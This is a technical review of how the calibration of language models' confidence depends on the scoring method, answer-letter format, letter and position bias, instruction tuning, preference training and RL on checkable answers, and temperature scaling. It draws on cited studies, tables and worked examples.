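The choice of scoring method affects accuracy a lot. On the elementary science questions of OpenbookQA, the 1B Pythia model scored 20.2% with the plain log-probability and 40.4% with the last method. These methods are meant for ranking answers, so a researcher who wants a confidence has to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Changing the scoring method will then change the confidence and the ECE for the same model.

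Listing the options should remove most of the paraphrase problem, because the model can copy one of them. As Gu and colleagues point out, once the first few tokens show which option the model is copying, the remaining tokens have a probability near 1. Yet calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format than with lettered options. One possible reason is that a model may start with "The answer is" or a remark about the question instead of an option. The same thing can happen with lettered options, where researchers have measured it.

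### "A" against "(A)"

The Llama tests by He and colleagues used two styles of answer letter, which differ in how much of the answer the prompt supplies. In the "A" style, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the next token should be the letter. In the "(A)" style, the prompt also includes the opening bracket, so the model only has to supply the letter. They also recorded the probability the model would have given the bracket itself.

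In the "A" style, base models gave the letters too little probability on MMLU until they saw five examples. In the "(A)" style, the gap between zero-shot and five-shot results was much smaller. The opening bracket's probability rose with examples, much as the letters' total probability had in the "A" style. Part of the uncertainty about how to begin an answer therefore fell on the bracket, and the letters' probabilities reflected the choice between options.

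He and colleagues express this as a product. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, and $F$ the format in which the model responds, such as starting directly with a letter. If every possible response belongs to exactly one format, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

This follows from summing $p(y \mid x, F')\,p(F' \mid x)$ over all formats $F'$, because every term is zero except the one for the format that $y$ belongs to. The probability of a format, $p(F \mid x)$, is the total probability of all the responses in it. He et al. call the uncertainty in $p(y \mid x, F)$ "answer uncertainty" and the uncertainty in $p(F \mid x)$ "format uncertainty".

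They then assume that a base model's answer uncertainty is well calibrated, and that worked examples help mainly by raising $p(F \mid x)$ towards 1. The results suggest this but do not prove it. Llama 2 70B fits the assumption most consistently across the seven tasks, which suggests that the assumption holds less well for smaller models.

Results from OLMo offer some support. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with three examples and with none on Olmo 7B Instruct. The model put nearly all the probability on the chosen letter when given examples but not when given none, although its accuracy was similar. However, the model was instruction-tuned, and the probabilities were averaged only over questions it had answered correctly, so the results show a change in format preference but not whether the model's confidence was calibrated.

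Examples may also do more than show the model which answer format to use. If Kadavath and colleagues renormalised their probabilities over the options, as their wording suggests, their confidence values already excluded uncertainty about the format. In that case, because calibration still improved between zero and five examples, the examples must also have improved how the models divided probability among the options.

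### Confidence with and without renormalising

In the "A" style, the letters' probabilities add up to roughly $p(F \mid x)$, so dividing each by that total (renormalising) recovers $p(y \mid x, F)$. In the invented example below, a model answers two equally common types of question and is right on 80% of Type 1 and 50% of Type 2.

| Question type | Examples in prompt | Total for all letters | Top letter, raw confidence | Top letter, renormalised | Accuracy |
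|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2 | none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | five | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2 | five | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 50% |

Without examples, the raw confidence is 0.56 too low on Type 1 and 0.20 too low on Type 2, so the ECE is 0.38. With five examples, the ECE falls to 0.03. The renormalised confidence has an ECE of zero in both cases. A researcher who reported only raw values would conclude that the examples had greatly improved the model's calibration, even though the renormalised probabilities of the options did not change.

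Raw confidence can also rank questions in the wrong order. Without examples, the model has higher raw confidence on Type 2, where it is less often right, only because it is more likely to start its answer with a letter there. Raw confidence gives an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than guessing, while the renormalised values give 0.66. He and colleagues report averages over MMLU, which don't show how often this happens with Llama.

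A prompt can distort confidence without changing accuracy, because multiplying every letter's probability by the same $p(F \mid x)$ leaves the same letter on top. When Gu and colleagues varied the punctuation, wording and examples in their prompts for five models, average accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the standard prompt's score. That is little evidence that ECE was stable too.

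### Preferences for a letter or a position

Renormalising removes the effect of format only if the letters' shares of the probability reflect the content of the options, but they often partly reflect a preference for a letter or position. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) tested for this with control prompts and reports that every model it tested preferred the letter A. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. In the Llama models, the differences in accuracy between letters were insignificant.

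The order of the options also affects more capable models. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when they reordered the options. They suspect that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest with the original order and that even moving options slightly lowered their accuracy substantially.

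A preference for one letter makes a model overconfident on the questions where it knows least. Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right, but gives the letter A 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. It will choose A with 40% confidence and be right 25% of the time. If a researcher asks the question four times, moving each option through every position, each option gets 0.40 once and 0.20 three times. Each option's average is then 0.25, which is calibrated.

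*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses this kind of rotation to separate questions on which a model keeps choosing the same option from those on which its choice changes. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option picks each letter equally often over a full rotation, so any imbalance between letters must come from the questions on which its choice changes. A count of how often a model answers "A" conflates the number of those questions with how unevenly the model's choices on them are spread across the letters.

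A single adjustment to all the confidences can't fully replace rotation. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) models how concentrated a test-taker's probabilities are, which it calls "sharpness", separately from the test-taker's preference for each position. Temperature scaling changes the sharpness, which can shrink a preference for A but also shrinks the effect of real knowledge.

For the weakest models, renormalising can make calibration look worse. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.05 and B, C and D 0.01 each on every question. Its raw confidence is 0.20 below its accuracy of 25%. After renormalising, its confidence is 0.63, which is 0.38 too high. Neither figure measures whether the model knows the answers, because the model doesn't connect the letters to the options.

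### Small models often cannot use the letters

To answer with a letter, a model has to decide which option is right and then match that option to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this matching ability "symbol binding" and tests it by checking whether a model picks the same option when the order changes.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models in both the lettered and the cloze format, with five examples in each. The table gives accuracy for some of these models on MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Chance accuracy is about 25% on both.

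| Base model | MMLU, lettered | MMLU, cloze | ARC-Easy, lettered | ARC-Easy, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 26.5% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% | 37.7% | 24.9% | 72.6% |
| OLMo 1B | 26.6% | 33.4% | 25.4% | 68.3% |
| OLMo 7B, first release | 28.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 78.9% |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 84.0% |
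| Llama 2 13B | 55.8% | 47.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 97.7% | 89.6% |

Pythia 6.9B answers almost three quarters of the ARC-Easy questions correctly in the cloze format, but does no better than chance when it has to answer with a letter. Its score with letters therefore understates how many of the answers it has learned. Adding five examples doesn't help. Examples can teach a model to begin with a letter, but these models still don't choose the right one, which shows that symbol binding (matching letters to answers) is a different problem from format preference.

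The ability to answer with letters depends on training as well as size. The two OLMo 7B models in the table are the same size, but only the later one can use letters. During its training, accuracy on lettered MMLU questions stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens and then began to rise, while the cloze format gave a useful signal much earlier. Gu and colleagues also found that Qwen2 0.5B scored 45.3% on MMLU with letters, well above the first OLMo 7B in either format.

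Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated the skill of answering by letter with a task that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four lettered colours. Every model they tested could answer correctly in words every time, so any failure had to come from having to answer with a letter. They varied the position of the right answer, so always choosing the same letter would score 25%. The July 2024 release of the OLMo 7B base model jumped from near chance to almost 100% accuracy between training steps 80,000 and 100,000.

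Confidence developed later than accuracy. At steps 100,000 and 200,000, the model ranked the right letter first nearly every time, but the letters' scores were still close together. It gave the right letter a high probability only after much more training. A calibration test on the earlier checkpoints would have found underconfidence on a task the model could already do, and the later improvement would have looked like growing self-knowledge.

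They also located where Olmo 7B Instruct picks a letter. They ran the model on two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, then copied the internal state at one layer from one run into the other. Copying the state at layer 24 of 32 switched the answer to the other letter, and the effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text.

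### Size and format are confounded

Zhu and colleagues tested Pythia on MMLU in the lettered format, in which the models could not show what they knew. The result is therefore even weaker evidence than its chance-level accuracy suggested. The fall in ECE with size may reflect how larger models spread probability over letters they can't use. Zhu and colleagues' fact-generation test avoids this problem because it involves no letters.

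Small OLMo models raise the same difficulty. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B scores 26.9% on lettered MMLU but averages 61.5% over ten tasks when each task uses its better answer format.

The answer format also affects Llama's results somewhat. On HellaSwag, one of the seven tasks that He and colleagues averaged, Gu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored 41.4% with letters and 78.9% in the cloze format. For Llama 3 70B, the two scores were almost the same (89.1% and 89.5%). Calibration improved with size in the Llama tests, and some of that improvement could come from larger models being better at answering with letters.

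The confound may also affect the 2022 claim. Gu and colleagues note that in HELM, an earlier comparison of many language models, only a 52B model from Anthropic could take full advantage of the lettered format. If the smaller models in the 2022 series were worse at symbol binding, part of the fall in ECE across the series would come from better symbol binding. Outsiders can't check this because they can't run the colour test on those models.

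When measuring accuracy, Ai2 handles this problem by testing each model in both formats and keeping the better score, as in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built a larger collection of 43 tasks, with a separate "Base Easy" set for decisions about small models, such as those with fewer than 1B parameters.

Keeping the better format for each model would be a mistake in a calibration study, because the small models' confidence would come from full-text answers and the large models' from letters. ECE could then change where the format switches, for reasons unrelated to what the models know. A fair test would use letters at every size, exclude models that fail the colour task, and rotate the options. It would report raw and renormalised confidence, along with the total probability of the letters.

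## What does instruction tuning do to calibration?

Instruction tuning makes most open models overconfident, and it affects large models as much as small ones. Preference training worsens calibration most consistently. Supervised tuning on example answers worsens it in some studies and barely changes it in others, probably depending on the data and the length of training. These results agree with the 2022 finding that RLHF models look badly calibrated, and extend it to tuning methods that Kadavath and colleagues did not test.

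### Base and tuned models side by side

He and colleagues paired each Llama base model with a tuned model of the same size: Vicuna for the first generation and Llama-2-Chat for the second. On average over seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model, from 7B to 70B. The accuracy gap between base and tuned models shrank or reversed as size grew, but the calibration gap remained.

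Five worked examples largely removed the base models' underconfidence but did not fix the tuned models' overconfidence. The tuned models already tended to begin with a letter, and they gave their chosen letter too much probability with or without examples. On some tasks the tuned model had the lower ECE zero-shot, but only because the base model was so underconfident, and this advantage could disappear when the prompt included examples.

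The averages combine subjects with very different calibration errors. On MMLU, the ECE of Llama-2-Chat 70B ranged from 0.05 for high school government and politics to 0.37 for moral scenarios.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models on 22,267 trivia questions that the models answered in their own words. It defines confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, show what share of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong.

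| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Wrong at 0.95 or above, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
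| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

At most 5% of answers should be wrong at this level of confidence. All five base models meet that standard, but none of the tuned models does. The standard is somewhat strict, because a three-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.86. If the limit were 14%, the tuned Llama and Mistral Nemo models would pass, but the other three tuned models would still fail. Lower accuracy after tuning explains part of the rise in ECE, but not most of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 0.10 while ECE rose by 0.24.

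The conversation format also contributes. Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models twice, once with the models' usual chat template, which marks who is speaking, and once with the plain few-shot prompts used for the base models. The table counts confident errors, which are wrong answers with at least 0.95 confidence.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain prompt |
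|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights, not the template, account for most of the increase. Their counts are less clear, since plain prompts removed 85% of the extra errors for Llama, 66% for Qwen and 49% for Mistral. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes part of the problem to conversation. It cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

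The format mattered less on MMLU. When He and colleagues turned the questions into conversations, worked examples improved the tuned models' calibration, but only to the level of the plain prompts, so the models were still overconfident.

### Supervised tuning on Alpaca and OpenAssistant

Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B themselves so they could vary the data and the method separately. They used two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions with responses, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and Zhu and colleagues took 11,000 single-turn English exchanges from it. They reduced the two sets to the same size, trained for three epochs (passes through the data), and measured ECE on the same three tasks as for Pythia.

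Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Tuning on Alpaca did more harm than tuning on OpenAssistant, and in almost every experiment the harm grew with each epoch. On MMLU, a partial exception, the model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch on OpenAssistant, but its ECE then rose quickly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first benefits from learning to follow instructions, but its calibration then suffers as it fits the data more closely.

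They also compared full tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. LoRA models were better calibrated on all three tasks. Further epochs often raised their ECE by only about 0.001, whereas the fully tuned models' calibration became visibly worse.

Zhu and colleagues plotted the responses by meaning to explain the difference between the datasets. Alpaca's responses formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly, which suggests that a lack of variety harms calibration. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them. Varying the number of seed tasks within one dataset would be a better test.

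Finally, Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model they had trained on Alpaca for three epochs. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, with rewards learned from GPT-4's rankings of responses rather than human rankings. ECE did not rise noticeably, even after three epochs of PPO. They conclude only that RLHF might do no further harm to an instruction-tuned model. This was a mild test because the starting model was already badly calibrated and PPO used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from supervised tuning.

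### Preference training on Llama and Mistral

He et al. measured calibration at each stage of two public tuning projects, using MMLU in the "(A)" style without examples. AlpacaFarm trained Llama 7B with supervised tuning and then PPO. Zephyr trained Mistral 7B with supervised tuning and then DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

AlpacaFarm's confidence rose at both stages of tuning. Zephyr's stayed the same during supervised tuning, then rose sharply with DPO. The supervised Mistral model was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration.

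*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports the same pattern for Mistral with a different measure, semantic calibration. The model answers each question 50 times, and its confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning. When the models answered in full sentences, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. The agreement between two such different measures is encouraging, but both studies used models from the Zephyr project, so together they test only one tuning recipe.

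### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Ai2's Tülu 3 adds a third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on their trivia questions after each of the three stages. The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so differences in length cannot explain the results. Entropy here measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of its answer.

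| Stage | Confident errors, share of all questions | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 3.625 |
| Supervised tuning | 1.16% | 2.818 |
| DPO | 2.79% | 2.150 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.83% | 1.936 |

Every stage made the model more certain. Supervised tuning quadrupled the confident errors, but DPO added the largest number of them, so the table does not show that any one stage is the cause.

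Neither column measures calibration directly. Confident errors can become more common because the model gives more confident answers overall, both right and wrong. First-token entropy includes uncertainty about how to begin a reply, which is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. This entropy fell by 37% during Zephyr's supervised stage, which left Mistral's calibration on MMLU intact.

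Two studies report ECE for the DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) used multiple-choice questions and renormalised the probabilities over the four answer letters. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) did the same on a different mix of questions and also measured semantic calibration on TriviaQA.

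| Tuned model | Xiao: MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenbookQA | Xiao: ARC-Challenge | Jin: all four tests | Jin: TriviaQA, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.051 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.132 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.142 |

These models are not a fair sample of tuned models. Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it did reasonably well. The figures also vary a lot between the two papers, even though they share several authors. Vicuna's ECE is between 0.085 and 0.142 in one and 0.058 in the other, and Mistral's is far higher in the second. In the results from Jin and colleagues, Vicuna is the best calibrated of the four when the models answer with letters and the worst when they answer in their own words, so overconfidence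 about letters is a poor guide to overconfidence in open answers.

### Training the format or the choice

He et al. also tested whether overconfidence comes from changing a model's format uncertainty or its answer uncertainty. They tuned Llama 7B with LoRA on an artificial task in which the model picked the option matching a word named in the question. Some training versions changed only the response format, some only the choice of letter, and some both. They then tested the models on MMLU.

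| Training | What the model learned to produce or prefer | Accuracy on the artificial task | Calibration on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.3% | – |
| Supervised, format | an opening bracket | 63.5% | intact |
| Supervised, choice | the right letter | 100% | overconfident |
| Supervised, both | the bracket and the right letter | 100% | overconfident |
| DPO, format | "(A)" over "It's (A)" | 95.8% | intact |
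| DPO, choice | the right letter over a wrong one | 100% | most overconfident |
| DPO, both | the right letter in the preferred format | 99.95% | overconfident |

"Intact" means close to the base model's calibration when that model is given five examples. The format-only models reached this level without any examples because training had already taught them how to begin.

The result for DPO on format alone shows that DPO does not have to cause overconfidence, and that a model can improve greatly at a task without losing its calibration on others. Training on the choice of letter caused overconfidence with both methods, even though the artificial task taught the model nothing about the subjects in MMLU.

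A likely explanation is that the artificial questions are easy. A model that gets all of them right should be nearly 100% confident, and this confidence seems to have carried over to MMLU, where it was not justified. The same could happen in ordinary tuning if the model can easily learn to produce most of the example answers.

The experiment used one 7B model and one artificial task. He et al. present it as a proof of concept, since there is no obvious way to train the format of an answer on ordinary instruction data without also training its content.

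### Why the studies disagree about the stages

| Study | Starting model and tuning | After supervised tuning | After preference training or RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, Alpaca | worse calibrated with each epoch | PPO: little change |
| He and colleagues | Llama 7B, AlpacaFarm | more confident | PPO: more confident again |
| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Zephyr | calibration intact | DPO: much more confident |
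| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Mistral 7B, Zephyr | close to the base model | DPO: much worse calibrated |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 | four times as many confident errors | DPO and RL: further increases |

The tuning data could explain why supervised tuning affected Llama more than Mistral. Alpaca and AlpacaFarm both contain responses to instructions that a model generated from a few seed tasks, whereas Zephyr used UltraChat, a large collection of dialogues. UltraChat is also synthetic, so synthetic data alone can't explain the difference, but a lack of variety in Alpaca and AlpacaFarm could. The starting model could explain it equally well, because none of these studies tuned Mistral on Alpaca or Llama on UltraChat.

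Differences in training method may explain the conflicting results for PPO. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA and started from an overconfident model, so they were less likely to see PPO worsen calibration further. The reward model could matter too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models for PPO often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

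DPO's loss function gives a more specific reason to expect overconfidence. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term in square brackets shows how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as this term grows, however large it already is. If 70% of people would prefer the first answer but the data records only one person's choice, nothing in the loss stops the model at 70%. Xiao and colleagues call the result "preference collapse", and argue that it carries over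 to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option.

Supervised tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. This loss favours calibration, for reasons a later section explains, but only within limits. A model that sees the same few examples repeatedly can lower the loss by giving each recorded answer a probability near 1, which fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that more epochs did more harm. The loss also does not cover questions unlike those in the training data, which fits the experiment on artificial questions.

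*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares the losses in a more controlled way. It trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on identical data from seven tasks, using supervised tuning, DPO, or the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Supervised tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and the highest AUROC, 0.879, compared with 0.809 for GRPO and 0.785 for DPO. Because the test covered the same tasks as the training data, the experiment shows that cross-entropy gives good calibration on familiar tasks, but not that supervised tuning preserves calibration on other tasks.

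Preference training is the more reliable cause of overconfidence, but Vicuna shows that supervised tuning can be enough. Its developers trained it on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, without a preference stage, although Xiao et al. describe it as an RLHF model. Vicuna was still overconfident at every size that He et al. tested.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when a program can confirm that its final answer is right. In its usual form, the reward does not depend on the model's confidence in that answer, so training gives the model no incentive to keep its confidence accurate.

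*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B in this way on mathematics problems, and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. Because confidence varied so little, it also could not separate right answers from wrong ones as widely.

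In one test, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) started with OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which had already been through Ai2's full tuning. It trained the model further on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and had it state its confidence as a number.

| Test | RLVR | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | before | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | after | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
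| Other tasks, average | before | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Other tasks, average | after | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

ECE on HotpotQA halved only because the model got more answers right. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate. After training, both scores almost exactly matched the error rate of 38.3%, so the model was claiming near-certainty for nearly every answer. The AUROC of 0.51 means that its stated confidence was almost useless for identifying the wrong answers.

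For models that reason at length before answering, the result can also depend on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation (learning from a stronger model's feedback on one's own outputs). It found that a model's confidence could be useful before it began to reason and unreliable afterwards, or the reverse, which a single ECE for the final answer would not show.

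### Tuning stages across model sizes

Nobody appears to have published multiple-choice calibration for each tuning stage of OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 at any size. The closest results are from Xiao and colleagues, who charted ECE for the base, supervised and DPO versions of Tülu 3 8B. It also remains open whether larger models lose less calibration at a given stage, because He and colleagues compared several sizes but only finished models, and the stage-by-stage studies all used 7B or 8B models.

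*Answering in the User's Variety* lists existing checkpoints that could be used for such a test, but OLMo 2's tuning differed across sizes. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Ai2 chose the 32B model's training settings separately, after releasing the 7B and 13B models, and switched to GRPO for its reinforcement learning, which removed the need for a reward model. Comparing only the 7B and 13B models would therefore be cleaner than comparing all the sizes, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

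## Is a tuned model's confidence still useful, and can its calibration be restored?

A tuned model's confidence is usually too high, but it still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and it does this better in larger Llama models. Dividing the model's scores by a well-chosen constant removes most of the calibration error on questions like those used to choose the constant. No single constant suits every model and task, and attempts to restore calibration have had mixed results on new tasks.

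### Fourteen chat models

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, by Plaut, Khanh and Trinh, provides the broadest evidence. They tested 12 open chat models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used up to 6,000 questions from each of MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (harder school science questions) and WinoGrande (working out who or what an ambiguous sentence refers to).

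They used two prompt wordings without worked examples, though a run with one example produced similar results. To save computing power, they ran the open models in 4-bit form, which stores the weights less precisely. They defined confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter it produced.

Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was -0.21, with a p-value of 0.47, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about half the time. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with AUROC, at 0.83.

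| Chat model | Accuracy, five datasets | AUROC, five datasets | AUROC, MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.835 |

AUROC rises with size in both Llama generations, but capability seems to matter more than size. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, yet it is about as accurate and has a slightly higher AUROC.

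Other families fit the pattern less well. From Yi 6B to Yi 34B, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 69.0%, but AUROC rose only from 0.668 to 0.675. Mixtral 8x7B was as accurate as Yi 34B but had an AUROC of only 0.616. AUROC also varied by task. On WinoGrande, it averaged 0.579, and even Llama 2 70B reached only 0.559.

### Why ranking can improve when calibration does not

Tuning can raise a model's confidence on everything, which increases ECE, and still leave the right answers ahead of the wrong ones, which keeps AUROC high. In this invented example, two chat models each answer 200 questions:

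| Chat model | First 100 questions | Other 100 questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% confident, 60% right | 70% confident, 50% right | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Large | 99% confident, 90% right | 85% confident, 54% right | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The large model is as badly calibrated as the small one, but a user who checks the less confident half of its answers will catch 82% of its mistakes, compared with 56% for the small model.

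The lack of correlation between accuracy and ECE does not rule out a size trend within a family, because the 14 models come from seven series with different tuning. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, tested several sizes of three families on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. ECE fell with every increase in size:

- from 0.504 to 0.380 to 0.301 for Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B)
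- from 0.324 to 0.273 to 0.206 for Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B)
- from 0.383 to 0.337 to 0.249 for Yi-1.5 (6B, 9B and 34B).

Higher accuracy alone could explain much of this, but the published tables do not give accuracy, so they cannot settle the question.

The 2022 claim that larger models are better calibrated was about base models, so none of this contradicts it. But most users deal with tuned models, which limits what the claim means for them. A larger tuned model's confidence is likely to be a better guide to which of its answers are doubtful, but the percentages may still be far too high.

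Plaut and colleagues conclude that tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that some of this information survives, but not how much was lost, because they did not test the base versions of the same models.

### Letting a model decline to answer

Plaut and colleagues also tested whether this ranking is useful in practice. A model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and lost either 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. It declined whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they chose using 20 questions with known answers.

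A calibrated model would not need those 20 questions. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is therefore 1/2 for a penalty of 1 and 2/3 for a penalty of 2. An overconfident model's confidence would exceed these thresholds too often, so the right threshold has to come from data.

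With a penalty of 2, declining helped the stronger models considerably. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

| Chat model | Answers everything | May decline | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | -78.5 | -6.6 | 87.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | -25.1 | 7.7 | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | -24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |

The improvement for Llama 2 7B is misleading, because a model that declined every question would score zero. For the other three, using confidence to decide which questions to answer scored higher than answering all of them or none. With a penalty of 1, Llama 3 8B improved from 17.1 to 23.5, while Llama 3 70B stayed at 56.8 because every answer passed its threshold.

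Twenty questions were nearly enough to choose the threshold. When half of all the questions were used to choose it, Llama 3 8B scored 12.6 and Llama 3 70B scored 48.4 with a penalty of 2.

### How temperature scaling works

Choosing a threshold leaves the percentages wrong. Temperature scaling tries to correct them. A model gives each option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ divides every score before the model turns them into probabilities:

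$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it.

Suppose a model gives options A to D the scores 10, 5, 2.5 and 0. At $T = 1$, its confidence in A is 0.993. Dividing the scores by $T = 2.5$ gives 4, 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 54.60, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These sum to 65.71, so the probabilities become 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02.

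The table adds two more questions.

| Question | Scores for A, B, C, D | Confidence in A, $T = 1$ | Confidence in A, $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 10, 5, 5, 5 | 0.980 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 10, 7, 0, 0 | 0.952 | 0.747 |

Option A remains the most likely answer at every temperature, so temperature scaling never changes accuracy. But it can change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC can shift a little. The model starts out more confident on question 2 than on question 3 and ends up less confident, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the three unlikely options in question 2. With only two options per question, the ranking would stay the same.

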